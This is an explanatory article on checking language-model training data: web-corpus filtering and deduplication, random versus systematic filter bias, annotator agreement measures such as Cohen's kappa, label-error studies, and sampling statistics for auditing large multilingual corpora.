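# Quality assurance and bias in language-model training data, from thousands of tokens to hundreds of billions

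## What is checked in a training corpus, and the two kinds of error

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. The text shapes what the model can do, so developers check it before training. This quality assurance involves finding and removing text that is wrong, garbled, repeated or harmful, and making sure that the removal has not distorted what remains. People can check a small amount of text by reading it, but programs do nearly all the checking for a large model, and a bias in one of those programs affects how every document in the collection is judged.

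### Tokens, documents, corpora and filters

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* estimates that in English a token is about four characters or three quarters of a word, and a paragraph is about 100 tokens. These ratios differ in other languages. A document is one self-contained text, such as a web page or a journal article. Developers also train models on instruction sets, which consist of examples, each a request paired with a good answer. The corpus is the whole collection of documents or examples.

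A filter is any rule or model that determines whether a document stays in the corpus. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) splits filters into two parts. The first gives each document a score, such as its length in characters or the likelihood that it is a Wikipedia article. The second uses that score to keep or drop the document, often by dropping everything below a threshold. Either part can fail on its own. A poor score ranks good documents near the bottom, and a threshold low enough to keep them also keeps the rubbish ranked above them. Even with a sound score, a badly chosen threshold removes too much or too little.

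### One web page, step by step

Most web corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that held around 250 billion pages in 2023. The teams that build on it take broadly the same steps. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) gives the settings for one such corpus in enough detail to follow. That corpus, FineWeb, contains 15 trillion tokens of English text and comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

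Suppose an amateur beekeeper posts 600 words, or about 800 tokens, on getting a hive through the winter. The post is close to the average length of the web pages described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open language model. That pool has 9.67 billion pages, with an average of about 840 tokens each.

The first step is text extraction. The crawler saved the beekeeper's 600 words along with a menu, a cookie notice, some adverts and HTML code. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version, but Penedo and colleagues found that it kept too much menu text and boilerplate. They ran an open-source extractor, trafilatura, over the raw pages, and a model trained on the result scored better than one trained on Common Crawl's text. Extractors can also remove useful content. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which documents a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, warns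 that many off-the-shelf extractors drop large amounts of mathematics and code while keeping the text around them. If the beekeeper's page had a formula for sugar syrup, it might be lost at this step, and the text passed to later steps would read a little oddly.

The next step is language identification, in which a small classifier estimates the page's language and gives a confidence score. FineWeb keeps a page if its score for English is at least 0.65. For a Hindi corpus, *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes two classifiers in sequence, with a threshold of 0.69 on the first.

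The next checks are simple rules that flag text for being too short or too long, having too many symbols or too much repetition, or containing a known spam phrase. C4, an older web corpus, had one rule that deleted every line without a full stop or other closing punctuation, and another that dropped any page containing a curly bracket, since curly brackets usually mean code. The punctuation rule would keep the beekeeper's paragraphs but delete the shopping list at the end. Penedo and colleagues tested these rules one at a time. The punctuation rule gave the biggest single improvement on the benchmark they were tracking, but it removed around 30% of all tokens. The bracket rule removed 2.8% and helped only a little.

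The next step is to remove duplicates. The hive article may sit at two addresses on the same site, on another site that copies people's posts, and in many of Common Crawl's periodic snapshots. Exact copies are easy to find. A program computes a short code, called a hash, from each text and keeps one document per code. Near-copies that differ only in a header or a date need a method called MinHash. The FineWeb team broke each document into overlapping runs of five words, computed 112 hash values from the runs, and split the values into 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight values agree in at least one group. If a share *s* of all the five-word runs in two documents appears in both, the chance of catching the pair is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 77% when *s* is 0.75 and about 5% when it is 0.5.

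Removing duplicates can change the character of a corpus. When the FineWeb team removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots together, the oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text. In a snapshot from 2013, the tenth that remained was worse than the text that had been removed, with more adverts and more incoherent lists of keywords. Presumably this happened because good pages stay online for years and appear in many snapshots, while junk appears only once. The team switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately, which reduced the corpus from 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion.

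The last step is a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document by how closely it resembles text its makers consider good. Some teams drop everything below a threshold. *Olmo 3* sorted its pages into 24 topics, divided each topic into 20 quality tiers, and chose how much to draw from each of the 480 bins. A chatty first-person post about bees could land several tiers higher or lower depending on what kind of writing the classifier's makers consider good.

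The order of the steps varies a little. *Olmo 3* checked language after applying most of its rules. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which built a European Portuguese corpus, tried running a quality classifier before the rules so that high-scoring documents would be exempt from them, but dropped the idea because it kept only 0.4% more documents.

These steps remove most of the web data. *Olmo 3* began with 252.6 billion documents. Rules and the language check left 38.8 billion, removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and further deduplication left 9.7 billion. The Portuguese corpus went from 3.44 billion entries to 1.65 billion after extraction, 731 million after the rules, and 148 million after deduplication. In both cases, about 4% remained before any quality classifier had removed anything.

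### From a handful of documents to trillions of tokens

How people can check a corpus depends on its size, and the sizes in use differ by a factor of billions. The table gives an example of each size and the time one person would need to read all of it, at 250 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year. The figures for the instruction sets are based on an assumed 200 tokens per example.

| Size | Example | Reading time |
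|---|---|---|
| Thousands of tokens | A handful of documents, 5,000 tokens in all | 15 minutes |
| Thousands of examples | Dolly, about 15,000 examples that employees of the software company Databricks wrote by hand | 150 hours |
| Millions of examples | OpenHermes-2.5, about a million examples, most of them generated by OpenAI's GPT-4 | 5 years |
| Hundreds of billions of tokens | The pool of academic PDFs in *Olmo 3*, 972 billion tokens | 24,000 years |
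| Trillions of tokens | FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens | 375,000 years |

Oepen, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) have released a larger collection, with 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. Reading even a sample of it requires people who know languages that few developers speak.

The number of documents matters as much as the number of tokens, because a filter makes one decision per document. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) examines open web corpora whose average text length ranges from 477 to 1,235 tokens. At those lengths, a trillion-token corpus requires between 0.8 and 2.1 billion decisions to keep a document, and many more to drop one.

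### What a checker looks for

Most faults a checker looks for are in individual documents. The content may be wrong, like a worked sum with the wrong answer. The text may be garbled, because extraction failed or because a machine wrote it to attract search engines. It may be in the wrong language, or it may be harmful, such as abuse or private information about a named person. Some developers score every document on a list of such traits. The list in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a Chinese and English model, includes factual accuracy, coherence, density of information, grammar, depth, leftover web noise and safety. Duplicates are slightly different because finding one requires comparing two pages, but once a program has found the pair, it can still identify the document to remove.

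A corpus can pass all of these checks and still have the wrong make-up. For example, the developers may have wanted a broad sample of English but collected one in which half the pages are sales pages, or in which medicine is plentiful and farming is nearly absent. Each sales page may be accurate, fluent and harmless. A reviewer who marks documents as good or bad one at a time will never record this fault, because it lies in the proportions of the whole collection. Finding it requires counting the documents of each kind and comparing the counts with a statement of the intended make-up.

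Small choices in a pipeline can easily create differences of this kind by accident, and the differences are hard to see. Mansour and Heckel took three English corpora, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, all built from Common Crawl with similar filtering rules and methods for removing duplicates. They trained a small model to tell which corpus a passage came from. It was right 74.8% of the time, where guessing would give 33.3%. On the easier task of telling C4 from FineWeb, the model reached 88%, while two machine-learning researchers who had studied samples of both managed 63%, against 50% for guessing. The corpora differed in formatting, vocabulary and subject matter, and none of these alone explained the result.

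### Random error and systematic bias

Every filter and every human reviewer makes mistakes. The effect of these mistakes on the corpus depends on whether they lean in a particular direction, a distinction that comes from the science of measurement. The JCGM, the international committee behind that science's standard vocabulary, defines random error as the part of an error that varies unpredictably when a measurement is repeated. Its average over many repetitions is generally taken to be zero. The JCGM defines systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably. Systematic error is also called bias, and *Types of Measurement Error*, from the US Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program, notes that repeating the measurement does not reduce it.

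Two hypothetical reviewers each check the same 100,000 good documents, 10,000 of them in a regional dialect, and each wrongly rejects 5%. The first is tired and rejects 5,000 documents at random. About 500 of those are in dialect, give or take some 20, so roughly 9,500 dialect documents remain among 95,000, and dialect's share stays at about 10%. The second mistakes dialect for bad writing, and all 5,000 documents they reject are in dialect. That leaves 5,000 dialect documents among 95,000, and the share falls to 5.3%.

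Suppose two reviewers wrongly remove the same number of documents from a corpus, one at random and the other mostly of one kind. The first makes the corpus slightly smaller, while the second also changes the mix of documents in it. Adding ten more reviewers and taking a majority vote would correct most of the random errors, but not the systematic ones if the new reviewers shared the same bias.

Whether an error counts as random depends on the trait in question. A tired reviewer might drop long documents more often than short ones but make mistakes at the same rate across dialects. Those errors are systematic with respect to length and random with respect to dialect. A filter that looks unbiased has usually been tested only on the traits someone thought to check, so it may still be biased on others.

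*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case like the dialect example. Of the 16 automated filters it tested, most were more likely to keep texts in the variety of English associated with white Americans than texts in African American Language, a variety with its own consistent grammar.

Systematic errors in a filter are easier to fix because they share a cause. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building text-processing systems, gives the example of a term that a program always misses because its dictionary lacks the word. Adding the word fixes every instance at once. Random errors, such as those from novel misspellings, have no common cause, and adding special cases to catch them tends to break something else.

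Some evidence suggests that the distinction also matters to models trained on the text. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) reports that random noise in the training text had only a minor effect on how well versions of GPT-2 learned to predict that text, though these models are tiny by present standards and the noise was artificial. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared the two kinds of error directly. Small models trained on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that merely copied the frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct one 59%. When they all followed one consistent false rule, the model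 showed no preference for the correct solution, giving it 48.8%.

The result has limits. Models smaller than 86 million parameters did not prefer correct answers even when the errors were random, and the correct answer did beat one false rule, which spoiled only the first multiplication in each problem. Krestnikov also studied errors in the text, whereas a biased filter may keep only true and well-written documents, so the experiment applies to the dialect case only by analogy.

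## Reviewing a small corpus by hand

People can read a corpus of a few thousand examples in full, and doing so catches faults that nobody had written a rule for. But reviewers disagree about what makes an example good. The usual procedure for manual review reduces that disagreement, though it does little about mistakes that all the reviewers share.

### Guidelines, double labelling and adjudication

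Suppose a team has 1,000 instruction examples and must keep or reject each one. It starts by writing guidelines that define a good example and cover awkward cases, such as a right answer reached through a wrong step. Two reviewers then label the same batch separately, and the team measures how often they agree. In the next step, called adjudication, the reviewers go through the examples they disagreed on and settle on a label for each, often with a senior colleague. Disagreements often expose gaps in the guidelines, so the team revises them and the reviewers label the batch again. Once agreement is high enough, they review the whole corpus under the final guidelines, including the examples they labelled under earlier versions.

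Annotators usually need training as well as written guidelines. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) asked people to score web documents from 0 to 5 for educational value. Some annotators in a pilot partly misunderstood the task despite having written instructions, so the team added a training session. Fifteen trained annotators then scored 511 documents, with three scores for each. At least two of the three scores matched for 78.5% of the documents, compared with about 44% expected from random scoring. For 14% of the documents, the highest and lowest scores were still more than two points apart.

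### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two reviewers give the same label. It overstates their consistency when most items are good, because two reviewers who keep nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. Suppose reviewers A and B label the 1,000 examples as follows.

| | B keeps | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 915 | 35 | 950 |
| A rejects | 35 | 15 | 50 |
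| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

They agree on 930 examples, or 93%. Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept and rejected examples at their usual rate but chose them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A and B each keep 95% of the examples, so by chance they would both keep 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95) and both reject 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). pₑ is the sum of these, 0.905, and kappa is (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.26.

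The low kappa reflects a real problem, since the reviewers agreed on only 15 of the 85 examples that at least one of them rejected. If each had rejected half of all the examples and they had still agreed on 93%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.86.

Two sets of labels with nearly equal raw agreement can have different kappas if chance agreement differs. For *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a collection of text about social groups, two trained annotators judged whether passages were relevant to each group. They agreed on 93.6% of passages for sexuality and 93.4% for skin tone, but kappa was 0.871 for sexuality and 0.725 for skin tone. These figures imply chance agreement of about 50% for sexuality and 76% for skin tone. On Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 scale, the kappa for sexuality is "almost perfect" (0.81 or higher) and the one for skin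 tone is "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80).

Some researchers think kappa understates agreement when one label dominates. *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context* (2026), in which teachers rated reading questions, reports low kappas alongside high raw agreement and adds another measure, Gwet's AC1. AC1 assumes much less chance agreement in such cases, and for the table above it comes to 0.92. That high value reflects the many examples to which A and B gave the same label, but they could not agree on which to reject. A quality review is meant to find the bad examples, so kappa is the more useful warning here, and publishing all four counts is better than publishing either measure alone.

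### What better guidelines can and cannot fix

Li, He and colleagues (2026) followed the whole procedure in *SciEval* and published the agreement figures for each round. Two science-education researchers scored 29 school lessons on 13 criteria, drawing on existing expert reviews. In the first round they gave the same score 60.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.227. After two adjudication meetings and a set of shared decision rules, they rescored the same lessons and agreed 89.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.724. Some of that gain may have come from remembering the discussion. The figures from the later full annotation of 221 lessons are more convincing. Both researchers scored 24 of those lessons, with 95% agreement and a kappa of 0.858. Only one researcher scored each of the others, which is a common compromise.

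Clearer rules can improve agreement even without meetings. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified political texts without discussing hard cases. For one task, they rewrote the guidelines with sharper definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and advice on mixed cases. Their agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two people.

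Some disagreement remains because more than one label is reasonable. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, reviewed their own disagreements. They had originally given identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected slips and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different but defensible readings. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites similar findings for two datasets in which people chose the better of two model answers. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were plain errors.

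Forcing a single label on borderline examples hides the uncertainty. Nakamura and colleagues suggest marking them as ambiguous and reporting the share of bad examples as a range. If 50 of 1,000 examples are clearly bad and another 40 could go either way, the range is 5% to 9%.

### LIMA and the case for small sets

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument for a small, carefully chosen training set. The researchers took a 65-billion-parameter model already trained on a very large corpus and trained it further on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a creative-writing forum on Reddit and 50 from an existing research dataset, and wrote the other 200 themselves.

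The team selected examples with automatic rules and by reading them. For Stack Exchange, they took highly rated questions whose top answer had a score of at least 10. A program then removed answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers that referred to other answers, and answers containing "I" or "my". They chose Reddit examples by hand because jokes often get the most votes there. They wanted varied requests but deliberately skewed the set toward a uniform style of answer.

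Crowd workers compared answers to 300 test prompts from LIMA, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, with those from other systems. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google Bard's in 58%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model built on the same base with 52,000 examples, most of them machine-written. In separate tests on a smaller model, graded by ChatGPT, filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange training answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples made almost no difference. However, only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 examples dealt with harmful requests, and it gave safe answers to just 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

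Later work has mostly supported small sets, although people now write little of their content. *LIMO* (2025) reports that a few hundred worked solutions elicited competition-level mathematical ability and beat training on 100 times as much data. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), three models wrote candidate solutions to 2,125 problems, and the LIMO team kept the best solution to each and then the top 800 overall. *LIMI* (2025) reports that a model trained on 78 examples of multi-step computer tasks scored about 57%, against 40.9% for one trained on 10,000. *PiKa* (2025) used a much larger set of 30,000 difficult machine-written examples, but reports that other open sets need hundreds of thousands.

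Zhou and colleagues explained their result by proposing the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge from the large corpus and that the later examples mainly teach it a style of answering. Critics replied that on many tasks, models keep improving with far more additional training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the claim measurable by asking how much information it takes to bring a trained model up to a given score. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance, but models trained only on the large corpus typically needed megabytes to gigabytes to reach the best available performance. A thousand good examples can bring out much of what a model has learned, but the large corpus it learned from still has to be checked.

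### Errors that survive checking

Careful checking still leaves errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten well-known datasets used to test models. For each dataset, they had a model predict labels for examples it had not trained on, and a program flagged those where the model's prediction differed from the recorded label. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a random sample of the flagged examples in the two largest datasets. The team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it.

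On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. Rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.12% for QuickDraw (quick sketches). Among the text datasets, the rate was 2.9% for IMDB film reviews and 3.9% for Amazon product reviews. These are minimum estimates because nobody checked the labels that the program had not flagged. Northcutt and colleagues also found that most errors were systematic, with annotators confusing particular categories rather than making random mistakes.

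The figures reflect more than human carelessness, because some of the datasets were labeled partly by automatic means and the error counts include disputed cases. In ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, but in 598 of those cases no answer won a majority, and in another 597 a majority thought that both the recorded label and the suggested one applied.

Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 5.83% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, but more thorough checks give higher figures. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used two projects, from 2020 and 2026, in which people had relabelled the same 50,000 images. In one, annotators marked every noticeable object from scratch, and 11.1% of the original labels turned out to be wrong. The figure from the other project's labels was 15.7%. The two projects agreed on whether the original label was right for 86% of images,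 but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because so few labels were wrong, and kappa was only about 0.40. Guo also had one annotator check images from a harder collection without seeing other people's answers. This annotator's labels implied that 41% of the originals were wrong, and the estimate rose to 57% after Guo corrected for errors the annotator tended to miss.

Judging whether a web page is good training text is presumably harder than naming the object in a photograph. For *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to build web corpora, 16 AI graduate students and professors marked 499 documents as good or bad for training a language model. On average, two annotators agreed 71% of the time. Two people who mark similar shares of documents as good would agree at least 50% of the time by chance, so kappa could not have been much above 0.42.

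### Reviewers who share a blind spot

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) examined a dataset in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Much of the disagreement came from stable habits of individual annotators, not from difficult items alone. When two reviewers' habits differ, they disagree and adjudication can deal with it, but a shared habit leads them to agree, so nothing prompts a second look.

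A shared bias can even raise kappa. Suppose that 100 of the 915 examples both reviewers kept in the table above were sound answers in a regional dialect, and that both reviewers had mistaken the dialect for bad writing and rejected all 100. Raw agreement would still be 93%, but each reviewer would now reject 150 examples, and chance agreement would fall to 74.5%. Kappa would rise from 0.26 to 0.73, which counts as "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale.

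Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found two groups of raters who agreed among themselves but not with each other. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated the same 1,600 news summaries under the same instructions. Each group's average rating was reliable by the usual standards, at 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd workers. But the two groups' averages were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between 0.006 and 0.072 depending on which quality they were rating. The crowd workers' scores depended partly on which article was summarized and hardly at all on which system wrote the summary, whereas the experts' scores differed between systems. The data do not show why the groups disagreed or which was right. The experts had also seen one another's scores before a second round of rating, so the groups differed in more than background.

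A reviewer's background matters for some judgements. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, cites earlier evidence that people's beliefs and identities affect what they find offensive. Even LIMA had a mild version of this problem. One group of its authors wrote training prompts and another wrote test prompts, but the groups had talked beforehand, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that some shared assumptions were visible in the data.

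Comparing the labels with something outside the group can expose a shared bias. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends, among other checks, testing whether labels correlate with a trait that should be irrelevant to them. A quality review, for example, could compare rejection rates for answers of equal merit written in dialect and in standard English. The practitioners interviewed for the paper did not report making this kind of check. In *Beyond Agreement*, Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) argue that education researchers rely too heavily on agreement and should also ask whether their labels help to improve learning.

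In *DataComp-LM*, selecting documents that people approve of did not reliably produce a better model. One filter ranked a document people had marked good above one they had marked bad about 82% of the time. The model trained on its selections was still worse than those trained using several simple classifiers, including one that ranked such pairs the same way as people only about 73% of the time. *DataComp-LM* suggests that people may choose too narrow a range of text. The test used small models and 499 documents, so it does not show that human judgement is useless, but it is a reason not to treat reviewers' approval as the final measure of quality.

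### When reading everything becomes impossible

As before, this estimate assumes that one person reads 250 words a minute and works 2,000 hours a year. That person reads about 20,000 tokens an hour, so the time for one reading grows with the size of the corpus as follows.

| Tokens | Time for one reader |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | Half an hour |
| 1 million | 50 hours |
| 1 billion | 25 working years |
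| 300 billion | 7,500 working years |

LIMA's 750,000 tokens would take one person 37.5 hours to read, so two people could each read the whole set in a week and spend the next week resolving their disagreements. For a billion tokens, a team of 25 would need a year to read everything once and two years to label everything twice.

A corpus of 300 billion tokens would produce too many disputes between reviewers to settle. At about 840 tokens to a page, it has some 357 million pages. If two reviewers disagreed on 7% of them, as A and B did, there would be 25 million disputes, and settling them at a minute each would take one person more than 200 years of full-time work. The team would also need to train thousands of readers to apply the same rules.

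Ali and colleagues built a small model that produces about 11,000 scores a minute on a single processor, for documents averaging 690 tokens. At one score per document, it would process 300 billion tokens in about four weeks. People can then read only a sample, whose size depends on how rare the faults are and how precise the estimate must be.

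## Estimating quality from a sample

A team that reads a random sample of documents can estimate how common a defect is in the whole corpus. The standard formula for the number of documents to read, which *Sample size calculation for prevalence studies using Scalex and ScalaR calculators* explains for medical researchers, is

n = z²p(1 − p) / e²

Here p is the share of documents the team expects to have the defect, and e is the margin of error it will accept on either side of the estimate. The value of z depends on how confident the team wants to be and is 1.96 for the usual 95%. At that level, about 95 of every 100 such samples would give an estimate within e of the true share.

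Suppose a team expects 5% of its web pages to be garbled and wants to measure the rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. It needs a sample of 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 pages, which one person could read in two weeks. A margin of half a point would quadruple the sample to about 7,300. A team with no idea of the rate can assume 50%, which gives the largest sample, and read 9,604 pages for a one-point margin.

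The formula does not include the size of the corpus. If 5% of pages are garbled, each random draw has a 5% chance of producing a garbled one, whether the corpus has a million pages or a billion. Corpus size matters only when the sample is a large part of the whole. *Technical specifications on harmonised monitoring of antimicrobial resistance*, a guide to testing farm animals and food, suggests ignoring population size when the sample is under 5% of the population. Otherwise, the team can multiply the sample size n by N / (N + n), where N is the number of documents in the corpus. This reduces a sample of 1,825 to 646 for a corpus of 1,000 documents and to 1,822 for a million, and makes no difference for 400 million.

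The formula assumes a random draw from the whole corpus, so reading only the first file or a single crawl is not enough. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) examined the Slovak part of FineWeb2, the multilingual successor to FineWeb. They found that a content farm of machine-generated pages accounted for 5.32% of the 26.5 million documents. The farm was almost absent from snapshots taken before 2022 but made up 38.7% of one snapshot from 2023. A team that sampled only one of those snapshots would have badly misjudged the farm's share of the corpus, however many pages it read.

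The margin of error also doesn't account for readers' mistakes and disagreements. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a 30-trillion-token multilingual collection from which speakers of 23 languages read between 50 and 1,000 random documents each. It estimates that 24% to 30% of the Czech text is unnatural, such as word lists and obvious machine translation. But one Czech reader marked 34% of texts as unnatural and another only 1%, so a different pair of readers might have produced a very different range.

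### When the sample contains no defects

A corpus can contain defects even if a sample from it has none. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, gives the rule of three: if a sample of n items contains no defects and n is greater than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the defect rate is about 3/n.

The rule comes from the chance that a random sample contains no documents with the defect. If a share p of all documents have it, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ for a sample of n. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact limit in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which is close to 3/n for all but small samples. If 300 sampled documents are all free of the defect, the defect rate could still be as high as 1%. If 10,000 are, it could still be 0.03%, or 120,000 documents in a corpus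 of 400 million.

By the same rule, a team needs to read about 3/p documents for a 95% chance of seeing a defect that occurs at rate p at least once. That is 60 documents for a defect in 5% of the corpus and 3,000 for one in 0.1%. Estimating a rare defect's rate takes far more reading than finding one instance. The 1,825 documents in the first example are enough to estimate a 5% rate to within a fifth of its value. Estimating a 0.1% rate with the same relative precision takes about 96,000 documents, or two years of one person's reading.

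### An audit of 205 multilingual corpora

A small sample is enough to show that a corpus is mostly unusable. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) checked 205 corpora, each made up of the text for one language in one of five public datasets. Three datasets held sentence pairs for training translation systems, and the other two, OSCAR and mC4, held ordinary web text.

The team recruited 51 volunteers from the language-technology community, who between them knew about 70 languages. They took 100 random lines from each corpus, or every line if the corpus had fewer than 100, and one volunteer labelled each line. The main labels were correct text, wrong translation, wrong language, and not language. Volunteers also noted when a correct line was boilerplate or only a word or phrase. If no volunteer knew a language, the labeller used dictionaries and web searches. Labelling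 100 lines took from under two minutes to two hours.

The volunteers found no correct lines in 15 of the 205 corpora, and fewer than half the lines were correct in 87. Averaged across languages, the share of correct lines ranged from 24% in WikiMatrix, a set of sentence pairs from Wikipedia, to 87% in OSCAR. Much of the mC4 text labelled as Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, was in Kinyarwanda, which is spoken mostly in Rwanda.

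A sample of 100 lines has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, so it cannot distinguish a corpus that is 85% usable from one that is 90% usable, though it can easily distinguish either from one that is 20% usable. Where all 100 lines were bad, by the rule of three, the usable share is no more than about 3%. The labels add further uncertainty, because volunteers who did not know a language often had to guess. In one of the translation datasets, their judgements of whether a line was correct matched those of proficient speakers 79% of the time. The team also deliberately focused on the languages with the least text, so its averages do not describe multilingual data as a whole.

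For 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues compared the share of lines their audit judged correct with the translation quality of a model trained on similar data, and found a correlation of 0.44. The amount of data correlated more strongly with translation quality, at 0.66. The estimated number of good sentences, which combines the share of correct lines with the amount of data, had the strongest correlation, at 0.73.

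### What has changed since the audit

Developers of multilingual corpora now commonly inspect samples of their text before release. Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) followed the audit's approach when they built *MADLAD-400* from Common Crawl. Two of them looked at 20 documents in each of 498 languages, most of which they did not speak. They dropped 79 languages and wrote new filters for problems they noticed, including broken characters in South and Southeast Asian scripts. If all 20 documents in a language looked fine, up to 14% of its text could still have been bad, but the team only wanted to exclude languages whose text was mostly noise.

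Filters have also become better adapted to individual languages. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) set separate thresholds for more than 1,000 languages instead of applying English rules to all of them. In about a third of the 1,900 languages the team started with, over 10% of documents contained none of the words typical of the language, a sign that they were in another one. The team filtered those languages again using lists of distinctive words. Even so, for 70% of the language-script pairs in the finished corpus, more than half the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

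Language labels are now mostly accurate for large languages. In the samples that Oepen and colleagues inspected, the upper limit for the share of text in the wrong language was 4% or less for 18 of the 23 languages. The exceptions were Serbian, Croatian, Yoruba, Asturian and Bosnian. Bosnian was the worst, with 66% to 75% of its documents in another language, mostly Serbian.

 

Data for small languages is often still poor. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, applied the audit's method to Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and Switzerland. Of 100 random Lombard examples from HPLT 3.0, 12 were usable, which puts the true share between about 6% and 20%. In CulturaX, another web corpus, 7 of 100 were usable, and the other 93 were boilerplate, almost all from Wikipedia stubs that bots had written about towns and stations.

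### Stratified sampling

A simple random sample of a multilingual corpus would have missed most of these problems. Kreutzer and colleagues calculated that a random line of mC4 has a more than 63% chance of coming from one of eight large languages, all with nearly perfect text. Across the languages they audited, 93% of mC4's lines were correct when they weighted the languages by size, compared with 72% when they weighted them equally.

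Stratified sampling divides the corpus into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Statistics Canada (2023) advises making the members of each stratum similar to one another and different from those of other strata, which normally makes estimates more precise. To estimate the defect rate of the whole corpus, the team multiplies each stratum's defect rate by that stratum's share of the corpus and adds the results.

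Suppose web pages make up 90% of a corpus and 2% of them are garbled, while scanned PDFs make up the other 10% and 32% of them are garbled. The overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32%, or 5%. A simple random sample needs 1,825 documents to measure this rate to within one percentage point. Sampling the two sources separately, in proportion to their size, reduces the number needed to about 1,514. Taking 27% of the sample from the PDFs, whose quality varies more, reduces it further to about 1,145.

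The larger benefit is a separate estimate for each group. A language with 40,000 documents in a corpus of 400 million would probably not appear in a random sample of 1,825, but a sample of 100 documents from that language would measure its defect rate to within ten percentage points. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups, so it works here too.

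Sources vary greatly in size, and a fault in a very large website can affect millions of documents. For populations like this, Statistics Canada recommends always including the largest units in the sample. A corpus team could check some pages from each of its biggest websites and take a random sample of the others.

Score bands are useful strata because they show where text quality drops, which helps a team choose a threshold. They can also help reveal rare defects. Šuppa and colleagues gave a language model 300 Slovak documents and asked it to propose rules for finding defects, then checked the rules against a native speaker's labels. Two rules held up when the documents were drawn at random from the whole corpus, and four held up when they were drawn from the 0.49% of the corpus where the language identifier was least confident. One of the four identified a group of 1,717 adult spam pages.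 A random sample of 300 documents would have had a 2% chance of including any of them.

Stratifying requires some information about every document, such as its language or score. If collecting it would cost too much, Statistics Canada suggests sampling in two phases. A team could run a slow classifier on a million random documents, sort them into groups, and have people read a few hundred from each.

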